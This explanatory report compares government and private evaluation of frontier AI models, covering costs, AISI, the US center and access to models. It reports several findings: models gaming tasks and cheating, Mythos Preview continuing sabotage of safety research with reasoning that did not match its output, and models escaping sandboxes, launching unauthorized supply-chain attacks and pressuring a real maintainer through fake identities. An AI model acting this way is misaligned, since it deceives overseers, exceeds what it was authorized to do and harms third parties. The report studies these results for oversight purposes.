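# Government and Private Testing of AI Models: Who Should Do Which Part

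## Who tests AI models, what a test costs, and three ways to divide the work

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Companies test their frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the best available performance) before release, mainly for dangerous abilities such as helping with a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. They also test the safeguards, which include training that makes a model refuse harmful requests and filters that block them. Companies publish some of the results in a system card, a report released with the model.

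Governments and private groups test the same models. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The United States has a testing center in the Commerce Department, CAISI, which became CAISSI in autumn 2026. Among private evaluators, METR estimates how long a task an AI system can finish on its own, and Apollo Research looks for signs that a model schemes against its developers. Outsiders need pre-deployment access to test a model before its public release, and according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), they still depend on companies to grant it voluntarily.

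The usual argument for a second evaluator is that a company knows its own model best but also gains from a reassuring result. That argument doesn't settle whether the second evaluator should use its limited time and money to rerun the company's tests, run different ones, or check the company's work on paper.

### One test in three steps

One worry is that a model could let someone with no laboratory training make a virus. Someone has to design a test for this by choosing tasks that stand in for the real danger and defining what counts as success. Someone has to collect the results. And someone has to judge from them whether the model needs stronger safeguards or should not be released at all.

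Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the largest public trial of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 novices around Boston and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet alone. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked without guidance on laboratory tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group they came from. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

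Active Site, a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial with a researcher from METR, and an independent statistician did the random assignment. The funders included Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Each had a seat on the advisory board that authorized publication, but neither had authority over the design. None of these people or organizations decides whether a company may release a model, so the last step, at least for policy purposes, fell to others.

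Whoever judges the result has to know the test's design. The two percentages alone don't show that AI gave the novices no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, and with so few finishers their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group also did better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

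### Three ways to divide the work

Suppose a company tests its new model with written questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong, and reports a score just below the level at which its own rules require stronger safeguards. In a repeat test, a second evaluator gives the same model the same questions, with the same prompts and scoring, and compares the two scores. In a complementary test, the second evaluator runs something the company did not or could not run, such as a laboratory trial with novices or questions that draw on classified knowledge. In a quality review, the second evaluator reads the questions, the scoring rules and the company's reasoning without running any tests, and asks, for instance, whether a high score on written questions has much to do with making a virus.

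The industry uses its own terms for these kinds of testing. The Frontier Model Forum calls the first kind replication testing and splits the third into methodology review and holistic review. It classes outside tests as "robustness" when the outsider checks the company's claims and "supplementation" when the outsider lends the company expertise. OpenAI sorts its outside collaborations into independent evaluations, methodology reviews and probing by subject experts, with no separate category for repeat tests.

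Repeat tests can catch ordinary mistakes by companies. Outsiders who follow the written procedure may find that the company carried it out incorrectly, or that small changes in wording change the score substantially. The Forum suggests concentrating on results that are surprising or close to a threshold, like the one in the example. A company that expects its test to be repeated also has less reason to slant its report.

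Complementary tests measure what nobody has yet tested, as biology in 2025 shows. OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that on computer-based biology tasks, novices with AI outperformed both novices with only the internet and experts. But when Hong and colleagues tested people in a laboratory, the large advantage did not appear, which repeating the written questions would not have revealed.

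Quality review is the quickest of the three and the only one that examines how the company got from a score to a claim of safety. But the reviewer relies on documents describing the test, so even a careful reviewer will miss an error that shows up only when the test runs.

### Why honest evaluators get different scores

A model working through a long task runs inside software that gives it tools, keeps track of its earlier steps and lets it try again after a mistake. Evaluators call this software the harness. Building a good harness is a large part of elicitation, the effort to get a model to show its full ability, and two competent teams can build very different ones.

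Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite a cybersecurity benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of software flaws called buffer overflows. Another team, Project Naptime, built a better harness for the same model, which then exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it had several. Newer models also benefit from better harnesses. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 does better on long cyber tasks when the harness condenses earlier work, which keeps the relevant parts in view.

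Test results also depend on the computing budget, which evaluators usually cap in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI and the security firm Irregular raised their caps well above the usual level, and AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to seven benchmarks and up to 12 models. Scores kept rising past the usual budgets in areas including cybersecurity and mathematics, though larger budgets had only a weak effect on some benchmarks. Newer models usually reached higher scores at the large budgets, so an evaluator who keeps last year's cap may underrate this year's model more than last year's.

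Evaluators also have to decide how many attempts to allow and how many must succeed. An evaluator worried about attackers may count a task as solved if the model succeeds once in many tries, since an attacker can also keep trying. An evaluator worried about reliability wants success every time. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face platform, cites earlier research on a benchmark where performance falls from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent has to succeed consistently over eight runs.

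Model versions also differ, because companies keep training during the test period. In AISI's tests, one version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version later completed it in 6 of 10. The samples are so small that chance could explain the difference.

People can disagree about what to count as a success, even when they review the same test runs. METR's first analysis of GPT-5.4 suggested that the model could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tasks or their scoring, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

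A true repeat test is therefore hard to do, because the second evaluator needs a near-identical model version and the same harness, budget and scoring rules. If it changes any of them and gets a different score, nobody can tell whether the company made a mistake.

### What a test cannot show

A model that completes a dangerous task can do it, at least under those conditions, but failure doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability. The evaluator may have used a poor harness, stopped too early, or run into refusals, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart therefore argue that tests set a lower bound on ability and can never set an upper one. OpenAI similarly advises evaluators to report a score as a lower bound when performance is still improving at the largest budget tried.

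The risk of misuse by people depends on what an attacker could draw out of the model, so an evaluator who is better at this than any likely attacker can offer real reassurance by failing to find dangerous abilities. Evaluators can have advantages that attackers lack, such as access to a version without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart accept this argument in principle but doubt that current evaluators meet its conditions, especially when the attacker is a state. They see no similar reassurance for a model that acts on its own, since it might use abilities that no human tester had found.

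The top of the laboratory trial's credible range, 2.62, is something like an upper bound. But it applies only to the average benefit to novices in that setting, with those models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

When a second evaluator also fails to find an ability, the result is more reassuring if the evaluator tried hard and used different methods from the first. Two teams with the same weak harness will miss the same abilities. A complementary test therefore usually adds more than a repeat does when the claim is that a model lacks an ability.

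### What the tests cost

An automated benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that software runs and scores. The price of running one depends mostly on the model. *EarthVerse* (2026) lists costs of $3,272 for Claude Fable 5, $2,502 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $44 for DeepSeek V4 Flash on a benchmark covering Earth science and natural hazards. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass of SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming tasks, at several hundred dollars, while *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that some models cost thousands of dollars on it.

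Those prices cover running each test once. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 to run nine models on nine benchmarks once each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the cost at about $46,000 after the project added more runs. Running the original comparison eight times would give some indication of reliability, but the Hugging Face article estimates that this would cost around $320,000.

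A single run of a long agent task costs less than its length suggests. AISI paid about $10 on average for a cyber run with a 50-million-token limit, and always less than $60. Irregular's runs cost from under $1 to nearly $100. *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026) reports, citing AISI's paper, that Claude Opus 4.6's best attempt at the simulated network attack took about $80 and ten hours. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token, so an attempt of the same length would cost about $400.

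The expense comes from the number of runs. Five attempts at each of the 71 cyber tasks that McFadyen and colleagues used would cost about $3,550 per model at AISI's average price. Good test material can cost far more. A private evaluator told Axios that to make a harder version of one cyber benchmark, he would have to buy unpublished software vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

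Trials with human participants are much more expensive to run. Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million, or roughly $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year, according to METR. For comparison, the same post gives estimated costs for creating two biology benchmarks: $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Evaluators can rerun a benchmark on every new model for a small fraction of its original cost, but most benchmarks now become too easy for new models within months, which limits the savings from reusing them.

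### What a second evaluator pays again

An evaluator that repeats an automated benchmark pays again for computing, for staff to set up and check the runs, and for any delay the test causes, but doesn't pay to write the test. Another run costs thousands of dollars, while a new set of expert questions costs hundreds of thousands or millions.

Repeating a laboratory trial costs nearly as much as running the first one. A repeat evaluator would inherit the protocol and some experience, but would have to find new participants, equip a laboratory and wait another eight weeks. METR notes that most of a trial's costs are fixed, and adding one more model to a trial already under way is straightforward. A company and a government that both want such evidence would do better to share one trial than to run two.

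A complementary test usually requires design work that a repeat doesn't, but it produces new information. A quality review needs very little computing, but it does need experts who know both the science of testing and the danger being tested for. The Frontier Model Forum describes such people as rare.

Time may be the tightest limit on testing. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks, often through a single rate-limited connection shared with others. A bigger budget does not make a larger test possible under those conditions. METR's post proposes running trials about twice a year, outside the release schedule, and using them to check whether the quick benchmarks are informative. This works only if a company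 can still tighten safeguards after release, which it cannot do once anyone can download the model's weights.

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that companies, academics and auditors keep paying for the same runs because each publishes only a score, and that full logs in a shared format would let the next group start where the last one stopped. The GPT-5.4 correction supports this, since METR more than halved its estimate by having people review the model's successes. But anyone who relies on a company's logs instead of rerunning the test on the released model has to trust that the logs are complete and come from the model the public will get.

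### Who should write the tests

Most of the debate about public and private testing is about who runs tests and who judges them. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin School, is about who should design the tests. It adapts a framework from *Public vs Private Bodies* (Merlin Stein and colleagues, 2024), which compares nine older auditing regimes.

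The memo describes four ways to develop a test. A government institute can write it alone, which protects secrets and keeps the work independent of companies but uses a lot of public money and does little to build up other test developers. The institute can write it jointly with contracted experts, which takes some coordination. It can give grants to outside groups (companies can fund them too), which encourages experiment and replication but weakens control over quality. Or the AI company can write the test itself, since it has the most expertise and can do the work at the lowest cost, but it has an obvious conflict of interest.

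To choose among these, Thurnherr and colleagues first ask who is able to write a given test. That depends on how much expertise, money and access to the model the test requires, and on whether the work involves classified material. They then ask which of those candidates are suitable, based on speed and independence, and give independence more weight when the possible harm is greater. A company with a conflict of interest may still be suitable if a public body could check the finished test and would notice if it did not work.

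In their worked examples, the recommended tester differs even within biology. They favor government institutes for testing whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, which needs deep access to the model and possibly classified information. For a trial of whether a model helps people use unclassified biological knowledge, they recommend public funding for several outside groups, and perhaps requiring companies to write tests that others can verify. They recommend the same for cyber misuse tests that need only ordinary access to the model.

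The second example rests partly on an assumption that now looks wrong. Thurnherr and colleagues expected such a trial to be relatively cheap to develop because it involves no lengthy technical process. The Active Site team needed more than a year, and even after pilot testing they badly misjudged how many novices would finish. The recommendation to fund outside groups still holds, and it gets some support from METR's post, which describes skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money. But a government that follows it should expect to pay for standing teams, since a one-off grant would probably run out before the first participant started.

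## Britain: a government institute that runs its own tests

Thurnherr and colleagues would leave the most sensitive tests to government institutes, and Britain has one of the largest, AISI. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it in November 2023 at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. He had met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind earlier that year, and he recalled in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the speed of progress had surprised even them.

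Sunak argues that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework" and that democratic institutions should evaluate their models. The companies' conflict of interest would justify any independent evaluator, including a private one. His appeal to democracy is a separate argument for a government evaluator, because a government answers to voters for what it does about a bad result. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) adds that a state can draw on secret knowledge about weapons and attackers. AISI mostly writes its own tests instead of rerunning the companies' tests.

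AISI has the money to run its own tests. It says it has £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public supercomputing programs worth over £1.5 billion. The US center will receive about $10 million this year, according to The New York Times. AISI pays staff below the senior ranks up to £145,000, and many of its researchers gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies to work there.

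### How AISI gets a model and chooses its tests

AISI has no regulatory power, so it can test an unreleased model only when the company agrees. In 2024 AISI listed what it needs from companies. Besides the version the public will get, it wants a "helpful-only" version, without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. It wants to switch safeguards on and off and to train the model further on particular tasks. It also asks for regular talks with the company's own testers, and for their results, so it can calibrate its measurements.

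Accounts differ on how much companies tell AISI. The institute says it has privileged access to their development approaches, while The New York Times reports that the institute's researchers get no information about how companies train the leading models. Both could be true if companies explain how they build safeguards but not how they train the models.

In its first year, AISI picked models to test that seemed likely to match or beat the best available, using the computing power spent on training as a rough guide. It admitted this could miss other risky systems. It also tests open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In 2026 it found that GLM-5.2, the best of these at cyber tasks, trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. A company would struggle to produce a credible comparison like this, because it has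 a stake in the ranking and usually can't see its rivals' unreleased models.

AISI concentrates on risks where the harm could be greatest, where government has special knowledge and where it would not duplicate work elsewhere. Its 2024 list covered chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks, AI systems that act on their own, effects on people and society, and the strength of safeguards. AISI also tries to base its tests on specific ways harm could happen. To test the risk from an inexperienced attacker, for example, it might use prompts recorded from inexperienced people, since an expert's questions would draw better answers.

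The same document describes three levels of effort. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are worrying, staff spend one to two weeks drawing out the model's abilities by hand, inventing new attacks and reading individual runs. A large jump in ability calls for several weeks of work with subject experts, and perhaps a trial with human participants. AISI described this approach as an ideal it had not yet reached. The testers who told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks would have time to run the automated tests, but little time to check the results.

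To save time, AISI designs and reviews its experiments and drafts the report before a model arrives. The plan fixes the tasks, the scoring and the kind of claims that the results could support, which makes it harder to skew the analysis once the scores are known. Because AISI prepares its own questions in advance, it would need extra time to set up the company's.

AISI publishes papers and reports on some models, but warns that its tests do not certify safety. It shares much of its other research only with certain agencies and companies, The New York Times reports. One reason for this secrecy is that a test question loses its value once models can train on it. Another is that a full account of how a safeguard fails would help attackers. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from counting how often AISI disagreed with a company.

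### Claude Mythos Preview in a simulated network

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave access for safety testing to only one government body outside the United States, AISI. AISI published its findings six days later.

The main test was a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". The model starts with access to the network and instructions to attack it. It must complete 32 linked steps, from exploring the network to taking over all of it, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI also gave it capture-the-flag challenges, which are short hacking puzzles in which a model must break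 into a system to find hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

The simulated network had no active defenders and few of the security tools a real company might use, and Mythos Preview faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. The model failed to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", built around computer systems that run industrial equipment. AISI learned little from this about how the model would perform against industrial systems, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office network that came before them.

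AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a newer version, tested in May, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The gain on The Last Ones could be chance, but the Cooling Tower result is better evidence of a real change because no model had finished that simulation before.

By then AISI was also running out of hard tasks in its separate set of shorter cyber tests. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, using timings of real experts for more than a third of them and experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks have estimates of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI keeps that limit low so that scores stay below the maximum and comparable from year to year.

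In February AISI had used these tasks to estimate that the length of cyber tasks that models can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate software tasks. Agreement between two evaluators with different tasks is more convincing than a rerun of AISI's own tasks would have been, although both estimates rest on few models.

Estimates of the cost of one attempt at the network differ by a factor of about thirty. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) estimates $12,500 per attempt, or $125,000 for all ten, based on AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. This assumes that every attempt used its full allowance at $125 per million tokens. The estimate scaled up from Opus 4.6's best attempt was about $400.

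The true figure is probably well below Breunig's, because an agent uses many of its tokens to reread its own earlier work, and companies usually charge much less for text a model reads than for text it writes. Even $125,000 would be less than 0.2% of AISI's yearly budget. The people who build the networks and read through the runs presumably cost far more.

### What Anthropic had already found

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes three cyber tests that the company ran itself. One used 35 challenges from Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles. The model solved every challenge in all ten tries, and Anthropic concluded that the set is no longer very informative. Another, CyberGym, measures whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software. Mythos Preview scored 83% across its 1,507 tasks, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6.

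In the last test, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in an old version of the Firefox browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks, with some of the browser's defenses removed. Nearly every success relied on the same two flaws, so Anthropic removed those two and reran the test. Across both runs, Mythos Preview exploited four separate flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and not reliably.

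AISI repeated none of these tests in its published report. Both organizations used hacking puzzles, but AISI had its own set. AISI also used its simulated networks to test whether the model could link dozens of steps across several machines, which Anthropic's three tests did not measure. By this report's definitions, nearly all of AISI's published work on Mythos Preview was complementary testing.

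The system card also summarizes cyber tests by outside testers whom Anthropic doesn't name. The description closely matches AISI's results, including the first completion of a corporate network test and the failure on an industrial one. It gives the expert's time as "over 10 hours", while AISI says 20. The outside testers also checked whether the model could break out of a sandbox, a sealed environment for running software safely. The model could escape by using known weaknesses, but it found no new way out of an up-to-date, properly configured sandbox.

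AISI's tests don't seem to have changed Anthropic's main decision, which was to withhold the model from general release. Anthropic decided this after finding in its own work that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. It says it included outside results in its overall risk assessment, and they supported the same conclusion. The outside results also showed a limit to the model's improvement, which the card describes as "bounded" by the failure on the industrial network.

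That limit did not last. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that evaluators had tested two versions of Mythos Preview, an early internal one and a much stronger one that Anthropic gave to its partners on April 7. Epoch says the stronger version, which partners already had, was the one that finished both networks in AISI's May results. AISI's first report therefore described a weaker model than the one in use, and the public correction took about a month.

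As far as anyone knows, this did little harm, because Anthropic had restricted access to the model anyway. If Anthropic had released it generally, the public would have been using a model that could finish an attack the published tests suggested it could not. Andon Labs, a private evaluator, also did not test the final version. It had found an earlier version unusually aggressive in a simulated business, and Anthropic said it regretted being unable to give the lab the final one.

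Outside testers also looked at whether Mythos Preview would sabotage AI safety research. Anthropic again does not name them, though AISI published work on this subject the same month. The model never sabotaged the research on its own. When the testers started it partway through a record of work that already contained some sabotage, an early version continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview did continue, its private reasoning did not match what it wrote in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6.

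These results are hard to interpret. The model could tell test material from real use with 78% accuracy when asked, so good behavior in a test may not carry over. It is also unclear whether a model would ever start partway through such a record in practice. Anthropic accepted the finding, said it was disappointed, and judged the weakness fairly narrow. Anthropic had called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, and this finding did more to qualify that account than any other outside result in the card.

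### GPT-6 Astra and the question of scope

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI itself rated GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, "Critical" for cybersecurity. It had never given a model that rating before. The rating means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Irregular, a private evaluator, also found a sharp rise in capability in tests run with OpenAI. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real systems, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Neither model solved any challenges in the hardest group.

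OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) is more reassuring about how Astra tends to behave, describing it as better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many warnings for serious misbehavior as Sol.

On September 28, AISI published a result that seems to contradict this. In simulations, Astra carried out supply-chain attacks without authorization more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In these attacks, an attacker tampers with software that other people build into their own systems.

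Both findings can be right. OpenAI's simulation drew on everyday coding work, where a model rarely has reason to attack anything. AISI looked specifically for unauthorized attacks, and its simulations may have given the model more reason to attempt one.

Still, OpenAI's claim about authorized scope looks too broad after AISI's test. Astra may stay in bounds more reliably in ordinary work but less reliably when breaking the rules would help it succeed at a hard cyber task. Repeating OpenAI's coding simulation would probably have confirmed the good behavior in ordinary work and missed the problem on hard cyber tasks.

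### Attacks on safeguards

AISI's work on safeguards has a more direct effect on what companies release. Its testers try to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. On the day The New York Times visited, they used an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave instructions for a biological weapon. They had recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. AISI passes such findings to the companies, which try to fix the problem and report back.

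The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) reports that safeguards were improving, but every system the institute had tested could still be bypassed in some way. A company can't easily dispute a result like this, because a bypass method either gets the answer out of the model or fails.

Repeat testing makes more sense for safeguards than for hacking ability. After a company changes a filter, someone has to try the old attack again, preferably someone outside the company. AISI also needs new attacks, since a fix may block one method but not similar ones.

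### Tests with other governments

Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models together and to share research, access and staff. AISI lists the joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 that December as pre-deployment evaluations. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks.

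A wider group of institutes belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its joint exercise in July 2025 tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. The aim was to improve testing methods across countries, so the results are not a joint verdict on the models. The members met again before the India AI summit in February 2026 and in Seoul that July. Both times they published the points they agreed on and a list of open questions.

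Comparisons of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 show why separate teams can disagree about one model. Epoch AI found that some people who saw no difference between the two had been looking at results for an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. In AISI's tests, that version and GPT-5.5 each finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Other comparisons used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum, which hid the gap between them. When Epoch combined about fifteen cyber tests, including newer and harder ones, it estimated that the version of Mythos Preview given to partners was about seven months ahead of the trend, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead.

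Governments that test together can agree on the model version, the token limit and the scoring before they start, which makes any remaining differences in their results more informative. They gain less if they also share a harness and tasks, so it would be sensible for each institute to run different tests on an identical copy of the model. Joint work also spreads skills to countries that could not afford AISI's staff. Australia opened its own center in 2026 after AISI's chief technology officer visited to advise its leaders.

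### When a test reaches the real world

AISI wants to know the most a model can do, so it tests with some safety filters off and, in certain cyber tests, with access to the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how this went wrong. Its technical report, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, records 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet between July 25 and 28, from 122 attempts at two cyber challenges. Some of these actions involved real people and organizations.

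Models from both Anthropic and OpenAI misbehaved during the tests. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to solve its challenge through a supply-chain attack. It opened an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and approached a volunteer who maintained an open-source project. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into a project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer into approving it. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real harm. It is unclear how far Mythos 5 understood that it was dealing with real people.

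AISI had some warning that its test environments were leaky. In April it placed an open-source agent inside one of them to see what the agent could learn. Despite precautions, the agent worked out AISI's name, the identity of one of its operators and a timeline of some of its research. The test showed that a sealed environment may reveal more than its builders intend, although this is a different failure from attacking strangers.

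Models also break rules without leaving the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026) reports that all five models in one AISI study took shortcuts or did things the instructions explicitly prohibited. An evaluator who only counts captured flags may credit a model with a skill it never used. AISI has to read the runs, which takes much more staff time than collecting scores.

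Any second round of dangerous tests creates another chance of this kind of accident. If a government repeats a hacking test that a company has already run with the filters off, it takes on the same risk and learns less than the company did. The risk can be easier to justify for a new test. A quality review avoids it because the reviewer never runs the model.

The practical answer is better containment. On October 1, AISI published an account of its security changes and the work that remained. In September it had tested Astra for the same kind of attack that Mythos 5 attempted in July, this time entirely in simulation. Simulation makes a test somewhat less realistic, and a model may behave differently if it detects that its surroundings are fake, as Mythos Preview's ability to recognize tests suggests.

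### Who gets to test first

AISI depends on the goodwill of American companies and, increasingly, the American government. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026), citing CNBC, reported that the administration had begun deciding which organizations could use restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said participation was voluntary. But the administration had blocked two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and restored access only after weeks of negotiation. AISI was running Mythos 5 by late July, so the block did not exclude it permanently.

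In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models and decided to share the details only with participating companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that this leaves allies unsure how it will work. In September Washington reportedly asked to test new models first.

The order of testing matters because only days or weeks are available before a model's release. Whoever goes second may get the model after the public does, or have too little time to act on a bad result. The US has a clear case for going first, since the companies are American and an early warning could help protect American networks. But AISI has far more money than the US center, so putting the US first would delay the better-funded tester.

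Testing in parallel seems better for both governments. Each could start testing the same version on the same day and warn the other about urgent findings. The company would have to support two teams at once, and the governments would need to trust each other with results that involve national security. Their joint tests in 2024 suggest this is possible, at least when relations are good.

Access will probably become harder to negotiate as models become more capable. *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026), from the British defense research institute RUSI, argues that outside evaluators will need deeper access to more sophisticated models to help developers find weaknesses such as ways around safeguards. But companies and governments also have more reason to guard those models closely.

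Companies don't want to hand over their models, and AISI doesn't want to share questions that may draw on classified knowledge. In 2024 it was asking companies to guarantee that they would not log its tests. One proposed solution is to run the test inside sealed hardware that neither side can look into and that releases only the agreed results. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has run a trial with AISI and Anthropic in which the model and the questions both stay secret.

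This could make companies more willing to share a model and governments more willing to use their best questions. It would not oblige a company to take part or give AISI more time. It could also make it harder for AISI to read the runs, which it needs to do to catch cheating, because a full record may expose both the questions and the model's behavior.

### A legal right to test

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, has argued since 2024 that voluntary testing is too weak. Companies now largely control what AISI can see and when. The Ada Lovelace Institute also doubts that testing a model in isolation can show how it will affect people once businesses build it into their products. It wants testing to be part of a legal system in which a public body can demand access and stop an unsafe release.

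The history of Mythos Preview supports the demand for a legal right of access. A law could require a company to give AISI the version it plans to release, a helpful-only copy, and a minimum period for testing. Under such a law, AISI's first report would have covered the model Anthropic's partners received. A legal right would also protect AISI's access if a company stopped cooperating after an embarrassing result.

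But some of what AISI needs is hard to require by law. Its testers rely on conversations with the company's engineers about how to get the best performance out of a model, and those conversations could become much less useful if the company shared only what the law required. A British law would also have limited force over a company that trains its models in California and could delay launching them in Britain. If the US government restricted a model on security grounds, Parliament could do little to change that.

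Access of any kind would do less to address the Ada Lovelace Institute's point about products. A model that passes AISI's tests may still do harm once a business connects it to customer records and lets it act without supervision. AISI could test some of these products, but the businesses that build them know far more about how people use them. A power to stop releases would also change AISI's job. AISI has said that the science is too young for its tests to certify a model as safe, and a regulator that used those tests to block or approve models would be treating them as if they could.

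## The United States: voluntary access, classified tests and unpublished results

The American center has no legal right to test models either. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, under an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023. It gets models through voluntary agreements with companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first of these in 2024, promising access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, notes that the agreements left out other frontier companies and did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

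After Donald Trump returned to office, his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), observers expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI, but it kept testing. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow tests in classified settings. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that by then the center had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that companies had supplied versions with reduced safeguards. The total doesn't separate repeat tests from complementary ones or show how often the center disagreed with a company.

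The center's leadership has been much less steady. In April 2026 the White House pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency that houses the center, is now also its acting director. In the autumn the center took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), around the time Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

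In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* cited two former officials, speaking anonymously, who said the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

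AP describes no case of an altered finding, and the president already had indirect control of the center through the commerce secretary. Still, an informal reporting line makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a change to a report came from a tester or a political adviser.

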